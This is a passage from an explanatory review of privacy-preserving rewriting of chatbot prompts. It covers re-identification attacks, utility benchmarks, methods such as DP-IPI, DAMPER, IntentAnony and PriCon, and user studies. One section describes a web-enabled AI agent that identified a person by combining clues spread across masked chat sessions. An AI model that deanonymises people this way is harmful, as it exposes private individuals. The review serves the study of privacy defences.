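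Part of the explanation is that a single linked conversation is enough to identify someone. Suppose each conversation has a 10 percent chance of being linked, independently of the others. After ten conversations, the chance of at least one link is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. A rewriter that halved the risk for each conversation would reduce this only to 40 percent. Another part is that the first two methods did not change the subject of each conversation. A developer who works on the same project for months keeps asking about it, and changing the tone of the questions does not hide that.

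On WildChat, the attack recognised about 10 percent of returning users and wrongly accepted up to 10 percent of strangers. If the two groups were the same size, a claimed match could be wrong at least as often as it was right. That would be good enough for an advertiser but not for someone who wants to be sure of a name. The result for coders is much stronger, but it comes from only about 30 returning users.

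Even without earlier records, a provider can try to group anonymous conversations by author. A group doesn't name its author, but it contains more clues than any single conversation. Pham and colleagues scored such groupings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for groups that were both complete and free of other people's conversations. Their best methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as putting everything in one group.

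*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent identified someone from masked text. The researchers picked out 30 sessions that touched on private matters from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions in their own group, masked them, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining clues from different conversations, though no clue was identifying alone. There were at most 12 people it could have been, and a single success doesn't show how often this would work. But masking each session separately could not have prevented the identification, because the identifying information was spread across the sessions.

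A rewriter would therefore need to track what earlier messages have revealed, rather than process each message separately. If the warehouse worker mentions night shifts in one conversation, epilepsy in another and alternate weeks with a child in a third, each rewrite may look harmless, but the three together describe very few people.

### How much help the attackers had

Supporters of rewriting object that researchers give these attackers the facts they need. Xin and colleagues took their three facts from the record the attacker was looking for, so the facts were always true and relevant. The attacker also knew the person was in the dataset. Someone who downloads the same data without a target in mind has none of these advantages.

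The objection is right about strangers, but the paraphrased text supplied most of the recovered patient information and a good part of the recovered conversations. The attacker's three facts alone revealed about 20 percent of a patient record and 35 percent of a WildChat conversation. Adding the paraphrased dataset raised those figures to 67 and 62 percent. The attacker also didn't need many facts, because a second fact helped more than any later one.

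Three facts is also a modest amount to assume the most likely attackers know. The worker's shift supervisor knows the employer, the shifts and perhaps the childcare arrangement before opening any dataset, and would be looking for the diagnosis. A former partner would know more. A data holder who thinks differential privacy's assumption of an all-knowing attacker is too pessimistic still has to decide how much an acquaintance might know, and should assume some knowledge in almost every case.

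The forum attacker used public LinkedIn profiles and needed no private knowledge. However, everyone in that test had once linked the two accounts themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such people are probably easier to find than someone who is trying to stay hidden. Every profile also had a match among the candidates, so the 45 percent figure is likely too high for careful users. The researchers argue that the attack should not make more false accusations in practice, since it can decline to guess. But if most of the people an attacker looks for have no account on the forum, false matches will make up a larger share of its guesses.

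The provider in the study by Pham and colleagues had only its own records of earlier conversations, which many real providers keep. A user can avoid adding to those records but usually can't be sure that the old ones are gone. If someone has already asked the same chatbot about epilepsy while logged in, the provider has the outside facts before the rewriter first runs.

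## How much of the task survives rewriting

How much usefulness a text loses in rewriting depends on the task and on how researchers measure the loss. Published results for the same rewriting method range from almost no loss to almost total loss.

### Why utility measures disagree

A review can stay clearly positive after a rewriter changes the product, price and date, because many of its words express approval. A diagnosis, however, can depend on a single phrase, such as "worse after meals".

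Researchers often measure utility by training a classifier on rewritten texts, which mainly tests whether a broad label survives. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports that such classifiers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on three sets of posts. Predicting the outcome of a court case is harder, and Huang, Yuan and colleagues found that performance on this task dropped significantly when their tree-search system rewrote the whole text.

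Accuracy can also overstate how much of the task survives when most texts share one label. In *With Privacy, Size Matters*, the trade-off scores imply that about 96 percent of the Trustpilot reviews were positive. Sentiment classifiers trained on DP-Prompt's rewrites of those reviews were right 98.7 percent of the time, against 99.7 percent for the originals. DP-BART's strictest setting gave 94.4 percent, which is worse than answering "positive" every time. On tweets, which had three labels and were only half positive, classifiers scored 97.3 percent with the originals and 50.0 percent with DP-Prompt's strictest rewrites, no better than always answering "positive".

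Rewriting can preserve more of a text's meaning without making the text much more useful to a classifier. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026), Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues asked 294 people to choose the most acceptable of three rewrites, then used their choices to retrain the part of DP-BART that turns noisy vectors into text. Retraining raised similarity to the original by 0.65 standard deviations but classifier performance by only 0.03.

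Meisenbacher and colleagues also tried passing DP-BART's output through a model that corrects grammar. On Trustpilot reviews at ε = 1,500, one such combination scored 0.71 for coherence, while the best retrained version scored 0.43. The retrained version scored higher for similarity to the original, at 0.72 against 0.59. The corrected texts averaged only 61 percent of the original length, and they suspect that the coherence measure gives higher scores to short texts.

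| Measure | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | A broad label is still recognisable | Changed facts |
| Similarity to the original | The text is about roughly the same things | One wrong word that changes the answer |
| Needed details kept | The necessary facts are still there | Whether they lead to a good answer |
| Judged answer quality | A judge likes the answer as much | Errors the judge overlooks |
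| Accuracy on questions with known answers | The answer is right | Everything else the user wanted |

### A test with the needed details marked

Huang and colleagues built DelegateCI-Bench, published in June 2026, to measure over-disclosure and over-removal together. Each of its 3,167 requests has details marked as either necessary for the task or sensitive and unnecessary, with an average of about four of each kind. In a question about how to tell a partner that the user's father has schizophrenia, for example, the task requires the diagnosis but not the user's dwindling savings.

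Most of the 2,217 general requests are synthetic. Software chooses a task and the facts the task needs, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a request containing them. GPT-4o sorts the details again without seeing the original plan, and the request stays in the set only if the two sortings largely agree. Some requests are deliberately tricky, such as a letter that needs its recipient's name. Another 345 requests come from real WildChat conversations.

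The other 950 requests are medical exam questions with known answers. GPT-4o marked the phrases that decide each answer, then added personal disclosures with no clinical relevance. This makes scoring easy, but it also makes rewriting easier than it is for real messages, where a detail that looks irrelevant may be important.

The marked details also serve to train a rewriter. Its reward, R, is

R = −1, if any needless sensitive detail survives

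R = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − length/target)), otherwise

Here ρ is the share of needed details that the rewrite keeps, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, keeping one of four needed details would score 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the model gets a clear signal early in training. The second factor stops the model from padding the text to cover more details, because a rewrite twice the target length keeps only 37 percent of its reward. The penalty is the same for one leak as for ten. The model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, learns from its own attempts at each request, as GRASP does.

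Huang and colleagues compared it with PAPILLON and with PUFT, their name for the method of Ngong and colleagues. All three systems used GPT-4o as the remote model and a local model to write the final answer. The table shows results on the medical questions with two local models, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters (7B) and Llama 3.1 with eight billion (8B). A single figure applies to both models.

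| Method | Correct answers, 7B / 8B | Requests with a leak, 7B / 8B | Needed details kept, 7B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original request | 79.5% | All sent | All sent |
| Local model alone | 47.3% / 60.7% | None sent | None sent |
| PAPILLON | 59.0% / 49.2% | 55.0% / 46.7% | 80.6% / 61.7% |
| PUFT | 49.0% / 62.8% | 20.3% / 28.5% | 27.8% / 41.9% |
| Trained rewriter | 62.0% / 66.7% | 4.2% | 71.0% |
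| Presidio masking, GPT-4o answers directly | 64.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% |

The trained rewriter clearly beat PAPILLON and PUFT, but with the 7B model it did worse than ordinary masking with Presidio in every column. Presidio probably did well because the added disclosures were mostly the kinds of identifier it looks for. But on the general requests, Presidio let through at least one needless detail 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for the trained rewriter.

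Presidio kept 95 percent of the needed details, but accuracy still fell by 15 points. Its placeholders may have replaced ages or durations that mattered more than the average detail.

Keeping more details didn't reliably lead to better answers. With the 8B model, PAPILLON kept more of what the questions needed than PUFT did, but its accuracy was 13.6 points lower. Consulting GPT-4o through PAPILLON even gave worse answers than using the local model alone.

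Some of the loss happens after GPT-4o has replied. The trained rewriter sends the same prompts whichever local model is in use, but the final accuracy was 41.2 percent with a 1.5B Qwen model, 62.0 percent with the 7B model and 66.7 percent with the 8B model. The smaller models evidently failed to use much of the useful content in GPT-4o's replies. For an exam question, showing the user GPT-4o's reply unchanged might have worked better.

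### When a local model is nearly good enough

The trained rewriter added 14.7 points to the 7B model's accuracy but only 6.0 to the 8B model's, because the 8B model already answered more questions correctly by itself. Sending GPT-4o the original text would have added 32.2 and 18.8 points, respectively, so the rewriter delivered less than half of the possible gain with the 7B model and about a third with the 8B model.

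There was even less to gain on the general requests, where the 7B model alone matched or beat GPT-4o's answer to the original request 89.9 percent of the time, as rated by a judge model. The trained rewriter raised this to 95.3 percent, and PUFT raised it to 96.0 percent. These gains are small, given that the user has to send part of a private message to get them.

The low leak rates also call for caution because the test detects leaks with the same matching rule as the reward. When GPT-4o-mini judged the rewrites instead, it found leaks in 68.4 percent of the trained rewriter's outputs, compared with 70.4 percent for PUFT and 76.4 percent for PAPILLON. The most common problem was a combination of clues that pointed to a few people. The judge may have counted some needed details as leaks, which would inflate all these figures. By the judge's scores, only 11.2 percent of the trained rewriter's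 outputs were both highly useful and fairly low-risk.

Huang and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the reward missing, and each version did much worse on the goal that was left out. Without the penalty for leaks, the model mostly copied its input, and the share of general requests with a leak rose from 8.0 to 49.7 percent. Without the reward for keeping needed details, leaks fell to 3.3 percent, but the share of needed medical details it kept fell from 71.0 to 29.9 percent.

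### Details the user never gave

Rewriters can also add sensitive details that don't follow from the original request. The judge found such details in 7.2 percent of all rewrites. The rate was 6.6 percent for the trained rewriter and 9.2 percent for PAPILLON.

One exam question described a young child who suddenly turned pale, stopped running and recovered after 30 minutes. In the trained rewriter's version, the child was "playing with a pet Chihuahua" and had no previous episodes. The rewrite also left out the recovery, which could matter for the diagnosis, although Huang and colleagues count all the decisive evidence as kept. The rewrite mentioned a heart trace "on the next page", so the model may have been reproducing an exam paper from its training data.

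An invented dog probably wouldn't change the diagnosis, but an invented symptom could. If a rewriter told the remote model that the warehouse worker's seizures were under control, the advice about night shifts might be wrong, and the worker would have no reason to suspect it unless they read the rewritten prompt. The reward penalises excess length and needless details kept from the original, but it has no specific penalty for a short invention.

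### Whether more data makes up for noise

The damage that rewriting does to individual texts may average out when someone trains a classifier on a whole collection. *With Privacy, Size Matters* tested this in November 2025 with word replacement (1-Diffractor), DP-Prompt and DP-BART. Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote five datasets, the largest with just over a million tweets, and trained classifiers on 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each.

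More training data helped only slightly. On 120,000 news articles with four topics, classifiers trained on DP-BART's strictest rewrites scored 53.0 percent with a tenth of the articles and 57.7 percent with all of them. Classifiers trained on the original articles scored 92.3 and 94.5 percent, so ten times as much data narrowed the gap between rewritten and original text by only 2.5 points.

Meisenbacher and Matthes also combined utility and privacy in one score, the share of the classifier's performance that survives rewriting minus the share of the attacker's success that survives. For imbalanced datasets, they counted only performance above guessing. In their regression, a tenfold larger dataset was associated with a score about 0.31 higher, other things being equal.

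A higher combined score can hide a loss of privacy. At the strictest setting, an attacker trained on word-replaced text identified the author 5.0 percent of the time with a tenth of the Yelp reviews, and 29.3 percent with all of them, which gave the attacker more examples of each author's writing. The combined score still rose from 0.00 to 0.34, because the attacker's success on the original reviews grew even faster, from 8.1 to 63.5 percent. Someone who posts reviews would care more about the 29.3 percent chance of being identified than about the combined score.

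They also measured how hard it is to pick out a rewrite's original from other texts, by ranking the originals by similarity to each rewrite. On Trustpilot, at DP-Prompt's strictest setting, the correct original's average rank went from 521 to 1,045 when the set had ten times as many reviews. On the tweets, the ranks match what a random order would give in a set of up to 100,000 texts. This happened even with mild word replacement that left sentiment almost intact, so the test probably matched rewrites with the wrong original tweets.

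Some of the DP-Prompt results are also hard to reconcile with the stated privacy budget of 1.14 per token. At that setting, the likeliest token could be only about 1.8 times as likely as the least likely one, so the output should be almost random. The results on tweets are consistent with that, but a classifier trained on DP-Prompt's rewritten news articles found the right topic 92.3 percent of the time. That score is therefore weak evidence that text can stay useful under strict privacy.

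### Rewriting only the sensitive parts

Much of the loss comes from changing words that reveal little about anyone. In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in hospital notes that already had names and other direct identifiers removed. Their system looks for indirect identifiers, such as family circumstances, a criminal record or the time of an event, and replaces only those words, using DP-MLM to choose substitutes randomly.

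The test used 24,426 notes, with models trained to predict diagnoses, procedures, survival and length of stay. In the table, a prediction score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower is better. SanText is an older word-replacement method. All rewritten versions use the strictest setting tested, with ε = 25 per token for DP-MLM and DP-IPI and 0.1 for SanText.

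| Version of the notes | Procedures | Survival | Length of stay | Similarity | Perplexity | Patient identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed | 80.1 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 1.00 | 90 | 99.3% |
| DP-MLM, all words | 66.9 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 0.80 | 1,176 | 10.0% |
| DP-IPI | 80.1 | 75.4 | 66.1 | 0.98 | 157 | 8.0% |
| SanText, all words | 56.3 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 0.44 | 2,013 | 0.2% |
| SanText, identifiers only | 76.7 | 71.0 | 65.8 | 0.95 | 4,292 | 16.3% |

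DP-IPI kept almost all of the predictive value. The pattern was the same for diagnoses, where DP-IPI scored 72.9 and DP-MLM scored 65.5. In the last two rows, the measures conflict again. Limiting SanText to identifiers made the notes much worse by perplexity but the predictions much better.

The last column makes DP-IPI look more protective than it is, because the attacker relied on exactly the kinds of detail that DP-IPI changes. The attacker tried to match each note to one of 500 short biographies, which a language model had written from the original notes. The model was told to use jobs, family, habits and similar facts, and to leave out medical information. DP-IPI leaves test results and combinations of illnesses unchanged, so someone who knows these details about a patient could still look for them in the notes. Xin and colleagues found that such details were especially good for picking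 out a record. Baroud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to full texts is much harder to stop.

DP-IPI also depends on its detector. The detector found 94 percent of all indirect identifiers in the test notes, but almost two-thirds of these were expressions of time, which are easy to spot. It found only 37 percent of the circumstances around an illness or admission, such as an unusual accident, which may identify a patient far more easily than the word "yesterday". Most of what it flagged as circumstances was something else.

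In a note about an invented patient, DP-MLM changed "methadone", a treatment for opioid addiction, to "meth", and made a 54-year-old "young". DP-IPI left both unchanged, but it treated the patient's smoking as a lifestyle detail and turned a pack of cigarettes a day for 30 years into "Alcohol 1ppd x 50 months". The patient has chronic lung disease, so a doctor would want to know about the smoking.

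*Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* introduced DAMPER in April 2026, which applies the same idea to medical and legal questions on the user's device. DAMPER splits a message into phrases and compares each one with a few reference points that summarise known sensitive phrases from each field. If a phrase is close enough to a reference point, a small language model rewrites it, sampling each token from clipped scores. The model's training favoured replacements that differ from the original phrase but still sound typical of the field.

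In the test, a cloud model chose a diagnosis from four options. It was right 87.6 percent of the time with the original text and 78.1 percent with DAMPER's version. At the same total ε of 150, it scored 33.1 percent with DP-MLM's rewrites and 29.6 percent with DP-Prompt's, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Giving DP-MLM the exact phrases to change raised its score only to 50.9 percent, so DAMPER's choice of replacements mattered as well as its choice of phrases.

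DAMPER's replacements, like DP-Prompt's news articles, look too good for the stated privacy budget. At ε = 2.88 per token, the most likely token could be at most 4.2 times as likely as any other, in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Yet DAMPER replaced "burning sensation in throat" with "throat discomfort" and "obesity" with "weight-related issues", so the system that achieved the reported accuracy may not have provided the reported privacy guarantee.

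### What the guarantee covers when most words stay

DAMPER's theorem limits how well a reader can tell which of two messages the user wrote when they differ only inside the phrases the detector has flagged. Everything outside those phrases reaches the provider word for word, with no limit on what it reveals. Baroud and colleagues likewise say that DP-IPI's guarantee covers only the words it changes. In their example, DP-IPI changed 19 tokens and DP-MLM changed 94. At ε = 25 per token, the totals are 475 and 2,350, but the smaller total doesn't mean stronger privacy, because it leaves out the rest of the note.

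A sensitive phrase that DAMPER's detector misses gets no protection. The detector scored about 95 out of 100 on medical text and 67 on legal text, on a measure that counts both missed phrases and false alarms. The sensitive phrases came from fixed sets of 149 medical and 142 legal types, and detection would probably be harder in messages people write in their own words.

Which phrases the system replaces can also reveal something about the original text. In DAMPER's medical data, "cough up blood" counts as sensitive but "cough" does not, so a reader who can spot a replacement learns that the original was probably one of the more serious complaints. The theorem doesn't cover this because it takes the detector's choices as given, and the system randomises only the replacements.

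Missing sensitive phrases can also make the answer worse. In one legal example, the correct charge was illegal detention. A model prompted to detect sensitive phrases found only two of the seven, and left in references to force, beating and property. The cloud model then treated the case as robbery. DAMPER's detector found six of the seven, and the cloud model gave the correct charge.

Baroud and colleagues tried to close the gap by also lightly randomising all the other words, at ε = 100 each. The attacker's success fell from 8.0 to 2.5 percent, but a judge model counted more leaked identifiers than before, 4.8 per note instead of 3.0. The score for predicting procedures fell from 80.1 to 74.2. Every word then had a formal bound, but the total for a typical note of 400 words would be around 40,000, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

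A rewrite that lets a cloud model diagnose the patient also reveals the illness to the model's provider. The cloud model picks the right illness from DAMPER's rewrite 78 percent of the time, and the provider can do the same. Rewriting may still hide who the patient is, or details that don't affect the diagnosis.

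## How much of the user's intent and voice survives rewriting

Rewriting a prompt can lose part of what the user meant to convey, even if a model still reaches the right diagnosis from it. The rewriter may change the question, or keep it but remove the user's urgency, anger or doubt. It may also delete a personal detail that the user wanted the reader to know. The usual task scores barely measure these losses.

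### Same topic, different request

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, ran four DP methods on short messages about health and published the outputs. In one message, the user of a booking service feels unwell, needs a doctor, and asks, "Can you help me find an available appointment?" DP-Prompt, which paraphrases by drawing each token at random, produced these versions:

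| ε per token | DP-Prompt's output | What the user now seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | "Hopeinland specialists can get the stimulation." | Nothing recognisable |
| 45 | "How much can I expect for my doctor visit?" | A price |
| 50 | An advertisement for a website that finds doctors | To sell something |
| 65 | "I need to see a doctor. I need to find an appointment." | An appointment |

The second row is still about a visit to the doctor, so software that sorts messages by subject would probably treat it like the original. But the original writer wanted a time, and a service that replied with a list of fees would not have helped them.

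In another message, the writer says they learned last week that they have lung cancer and feel overwhelmed. They start treatment on 1 June at a named clinic in Munich and ask how to prepare for this new chapter in life. At ε = 65, DP-Prompt kept the tumour, the clinic, the city and the date but dropped the question. DP-BART, which adds noise to a representation of the whole text, produced a message whose writer has a terminal illness and is "very, very excited" about the new chapter. Rewriters also invent facts, but reversing an emotion may do more harm because it changes how a reader would respond to the whole message.

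A similarity score doesn't show whether a rewrite kept the user's request. For each example in the study, the researchers ran a method 20 times and kept the output closest to a target similarity, where 1 means identical. The target was 0.8 for the cancer message that lost its question and 0.6 for the excited patient. Because the researchers picked outputs this way, the examples can't show how often rewriting changes a request.

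### Deciding from the intent what to keep

A personal detail is sometimes the point of a message. If someone writes that they are a nurse and would never take a certain pill, the job is the reason to listen to them, and a rewriter that always hides occupations removes it. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, designed a system called IntentAnony to avoid this. It works in four steps:

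1. A language model scores the text from 0 to 1 on five intents: self-expression, social interaction, showing professional skill, sharing information, and sensitive disclosure. A text can have several.
2. The model guesses the writer's attributes, such as age and occupation, and lists the words that led to each guess. Shen and colleagues call this list an evidence chain.
3. For each attribute, the model sets an exposure level, from L0 to L3 or a complete ban, according to the intents and how sensitive the attribute is.
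4. The model changes only words in the evidence chains. It keeps or generalises those that the intent needs, and removes or blurs the rest.

Shen and colleagues define the third step inconsistently. They describe L0 as the lightest change in their main text but as the most general wording in their prompt. When a text has several intents, their formula takes the lowest level, which they call conservative, but by the main text's definition the lowest level protects least. The system also rewrites in a single pass, so no simulated attacker checks whether the clues are gone. This takes fewer tokens than adversarial anonymisation, which rewrites repeatedly in response to an attacker's guesses and used 2.8 times as many.

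One example is a cheerful comment in which a 62-year-old engineer in Oslo recommends surprise outings and describes a picnic with brown cheese in Frogner Park and a trip to the Viking Ship Museum, their first since university. DIPPER, an ordinary paraphrasing model, kept the city, the park, the museum and the student days, but dropped chatty touches such as "ya know" and "Good times". IntentAnony kept the chatty tone but replaced the identifying details with "the city", "a local park", "a nearby museum" and "my earlier days". RUPTA, which checks each rewrite against a task, changed nearly every "we" to "I", perhaps to hide that the writer is married. As a result, the writer sounds alone at the picnic, and the advice to learn something new "together" no longer includes that word.

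The main test used comments by 458 authors from PersonalReddit, a collection of Reddit-style texts with labelled attributes. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the attacker and judge, and it also rewrote the comments for the last three methods in the table. BLEU and ROUGE measure word overlap with the original.

| Version | Attributes guessed | Meaning | Readability | Nothing invented | BLEU | ROUGE | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
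| Original | 0.650 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Azure masking | 0.411 | 0.787 | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.957 | 0.833 |
| DIPPER | 0.614 | 0.937 | 0.970 | 0.948 | 0.247 | 0.676 | 0.625 |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 0.365 | 0.833 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.789 |
| RUPTA | 0.417 | 0.826 | 0.990 | 0.873 | 0.745 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| IntentAnony | 0.353 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.923 |

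Plain paraphrase with DIPPER reduced the attacker's success only from 0.650 to 0.614, as one would expect when the facts stay in the text. It also had the lowest utility score, but that score is misleading. The published scores fit a formula in which BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap in wording, count for a third each and the judge's three ratings share the remaining third. A paraphraser changes the wording, so it does badly on two-thirds of this measure even when it preserves the meaning. On the judge's ratings alone, DIPPER averages 0.95, second only to IntentAnony at 0.99.

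IntentAnony also benefits from the measure, because its prompt instructs the model to keep BLEU and ROUGE as high as possible. Shen and colleagues score each method by subtracting the share of utility it loses from the share of the attacker's success it removes. IntentAnony scores 0.15 higher than adversarial anonymisation, but the lead would shrink to about 0.06 if only the judge's ratings counted as utility.

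The protection is also uneven. The attacker's success fell from 0.593 to 0.098 for location and from 0.574 to 0.204 for occupation, but rose slightly for income, from 0.736 to 0.745. In a second collection of comments, which were synthetic, the proportion of attributes the attacker guessed was 0.410 after IntentAnony and 0.334 after adversarial anonymisation.

Human ratings are better evidence that IntentAnony preserves intent, because they don't depend on word overlap. Ten people compared the five methods on 100 texts from each collection, without knowing which method produced which version. They gave IntentAnony 7.5 out of 10 for keeping the meaning and intent and 8.0 for sounding natural and expressive. Adversarial anonymisation got 6.7 and 6.8, and the two methods tied on perceived privacy at 7.5. DIPPER came second for meaning and intent, with 6.9, but scored only 4.4 for privacy. The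 raters had not written the texts, so they had to infer the intent.

Shen and colleagues removed every text whose intent was unclear, which made the task easier than it would be with ordinary messages. Even so, the intents DeepSeek recognised scored only 0.70 out of 1 for overlap with human labels, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.78. The intent categories are also very broad. A request for an appointment and a question about its price would both count mainly as social interaction, so the system could not tell from the intent scores alone that it had turned one into the other.

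### A flatter voice

Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, measured how differentially private (DP) rewriting changes writing style. Arnold rewrote 9,691 web documents, ranging from personal blogs and forum discussions to legal terms, at ε from 10 to 250 per token, using DP-Paraphrase, which writes new sentences, and DP-MLM, which replaces single words.

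Software then counted 67 grammatical features, such as pronouns, questions and past-tense verbs. The linguist Douglas Biber had found that these features tend to occur together in ways that separate one kind of English from another. Each text gets a score on four of Biber's dimensions:

D = Σ z⁺ − Σ z⁻

Each z is the frequency of one feature, in standard deviations from the average. The first sum covers features typical of one end of the dimension, and the second covers features typical of the other. For example, personal pronouns and direct questions raise the score on the dimension that runs from involved to informational writing. Arnold set the original texts at zero and measured how far each rewriter moved them.

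Both rewriters made the texts more impersonal and informational, with DP-Paraphrase shifting them about twice as far as DP-MLM. DP-Paraphrase also made them much less persuasive and turned stories into detached statements, while DP-MLM did both far less. Personal pronouns, direct questions, and words for time and place became much rarer. DP-Paraphrase used fewer clauses with "because" and "although", and about 2.5 times as many with words like "while" and "whereas". Its rewrites can therefore list the writer's circumstances without explaining how one led to another.

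As ε rose, DP-MLM's output came closer to the original style. DP-Paraphrase's never did, even when its privacy guarantee had become almost meaningless. Arnold attributes this to the narrow set of examples from which its GPT-2 model learned to paraphrase. Those examples came from news reports, which would explain much of the impersonal tone. At the lowest setting, ε = 10, both methods often produce incoherent text, so a lack of questions there is weak evidence about style. The study didn't test either rewriter without the privacy mechanism, so it doesn't show how much of the flattening that mechanism causes. Both methods also use old, small models. IntentAnony's Oslo comment suggests that a current model can keep a chatty tone, although IntentAnony has no formal privacy guarantee.

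A flat rewrite does most harm to people who need the reader to act. Suppose a tenant writes, "I've rung you four times since Monday and water is still coming through my ceiling. Will someone please come today?" Without the pronouns, the time words and the question, this might become "Several calls about a ceiling leak have received no reply." A classifier would still file this correctly as a complaint about a leak, but a reader wouldn't know that the leak is in the writer's home or that the writer wants someone to come today. The same applies to an appeal against a refused benefit or a message to a counsellor, where the strength of feeling may be why the reader responds to that message first.

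Other writers may want a flat voice, such as an employee reporting misconduct who could be recognised by a turn of phrase. Arnold didn't test whether the flattened texts were harder to trace to their writers, so the study doesn't show whether losing their voice gave them any privacy.

### What people accept

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues also asked people how much of this damage they would tolerate. Their 721 participants, from 41 countries, each read ten scenarios in which a man types a health question to ChatGPT or a booking chatbot and the company asks to keep a copy. A five-position slider showed the original message and four rewrites, each more private than the last. The researchers varied the rewriting method, how sensitive the message was, and the reason the company gave.

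Participants kept the original text in 59.1 percent of 7,210 choices and picked the most private version in 2.3 percent, even though they said they cared about privacy, averaging 6.2 out of 7 on a standard questionnaire. The instructions also made clear that rewriting would affect only the stored copy, so even a garbled version would not have changed the chatbot's reply.

They might still accept a good rewrite, because the slider started at the original, people tend to stay with whatever they see first, and many of the alternatives were close to gibberish. The rewriting method affected people's choices more than the sensitivity of the message or the company's reason did, although all three effects were small. People accepted more privacy from DP-Prompt and DP-BART, which write fluent sentences, than from the two methods that replace words. One participant reported choosing "the sentences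 which made the most sense written down". This is a reasonable way to choose, but it favours fluency over accuracy, and a fluent rewrite can be wrong, like DP-BART's one about the excited cancer patient.

Meisenbacher and colleagues looked at acceptability more directly in their 2026 survey of 294 people, which also supplied the preferences for retraining DP-BART. Participants had to choose one of three rewrites, all produced by the same method at the same setting, and couldn't reject all three. The survey's conclusion that people generally don't accept DP text is therefore based mainly on comments from 211 participants.

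Many commenters said they picked the least bad option. They put coherent meaning ahead of privacy and objected to rewrites that reversed a fact. They tended to think of privacy as hiding particular names and places, and some asked why a method had altered harmless words, which differential privacy does by design. Some also wanted the tone preserved, though only 6 percent of the passages the researchers coded concerned context, including tone.

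Participants often disagreed about which rewrite was best. Their agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, which Meisenbacher and colleagues attribute partly to having only four votes per question. The instructions also asked people to weigh meaning, privacy and fluency together, so they could disagree because their priorities differed. Retraining on the votes helped, but a judge model still rated the best retrained versions of DP-BART no higher than 0.20 out of 1 for acceptability at ε = 250, and 0.55 at ε = 1,500.

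In both surveys, people judged messages that someone else had written. Writers know their own intent, so one remedy is to let them rewrite their own text, or at least approve the rewrite. But they may not know which words reveal private information. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants edited texts to stop a model from inferring a fact about the writer. One deleted "career-wise" and produced "MBA felt right doors opened personally", which still reveals the degree. Participants and ChatGPT each succeeded on some texts where the other failed.

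### When the request is the secret

All of this assumes that the recipient is allowed to know what the user wants, but a company rebalancing its investments or rescheduling a production line may need to hide that. Wang and colleagues divide such a secret into the context, which is the setting (such as hospitals short of supplies), and the operation, which is what the user wants done (such as dividing a limited stock). Their system, PriCon, can hide the context by retelling the problem as a different story. Hiding the operation as well requires turning it into a different kind of problem with the same solution.

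In the hospital example, PriCon turns the division of supplies into a search for the cheapest route through a network. For one type of supply, it works like this:

1. The network has a layer for each hospital. Being at point b in layer h means that the first h hospitals have received b units between them.
2. A step from point b − x in one layer to point b in the next gives hospital h a total of x units. The step costs w × ℓ(d − x), where d is what the hospital needs, w is its priority, and ℓ measures the harm done by a shortage.
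3. The cheapest route from the first layer to the last gives the division that does the least harm overall.

The local model then describes the network as a communications system and prompts the remote model for a way to find the cheapest path for data. The remote model returns a method, and the device runs it on the real numbers. With ten units and three hospitals, a route through points 0, 6, 8 and 10 means the hospitals get 6, 2 and 2 units. In another case, PriCon turned a logic puzzle about neighbours and their pets into one about planning a tasting menu.

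Hiding both the context and the operation matters because each can reveal the other. When PriCon hid only the context, the remote model's first guess at the operation was still right 31 to 59 percent of the time. When it hid both, that fell to zero. Another approach sends the real request among decoys, but with 20 decoys the first guess at the operation was still right 18 to 30 percent of the time.

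Disguising requests with PriCon took an average of 5.6 to 7.2 exchanges with the remote model per task and 2.0 to 2.5 million tokens, compared with one exchange and 0.5 to 0.65 million tokens for asking directly. Using the 20 decoys took 36 to 40 exchanges and 11 to 13 million tokens. PriCon can store successful disguises and reuse them for similar problems, which cut the number of exchanges to about a fifth in demanding cases.

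Wang and colleagues report that PriCon solved every part of all 100 tasks, but so did every other method they tried, including asking directly. The tasks were therefore so easy for the remote model that a small loss of quality would not have shown up. The study included only tasks that all three of its local models had failed to solve alone. One of those models was GPT-4o mini, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, so using it would have sent the original problem off the user's device. The privacy result is based on one remote model's guesses. A provider that knew about PriCon could try to infer from the network what kinds of problem produce it.

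The method also needs a problem that makes sense outside its original setting. Complex operations may have no equivalent that can be reliably converted back to the original. Factual questions are harder still, because a user can't ask about a particular drug's side effects by telling a story about something else. For these questions, Wang and colleagues suggest looking up the answer in documents stored on the device.

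## What the census dispute shows about noise, coarsening and who decides

People who rewrite their own prompts give up some accuracy for their own privacy. A census office makes that trade for a whole country. Residents must answer its questions, and others, such as city planners and people who draw voting districts, need accurate published results. In 2018 the US Census Bureau announced that it would protect the 2020 census with differential privacy (DP). Americans have argued ever since about what counts as a breach of privacy and who may give up accuracy to prevent one. Researchers who work on rewritten text also disagree about both matters, but they have far less experience debating them publicly.

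### How the 2020 system worked

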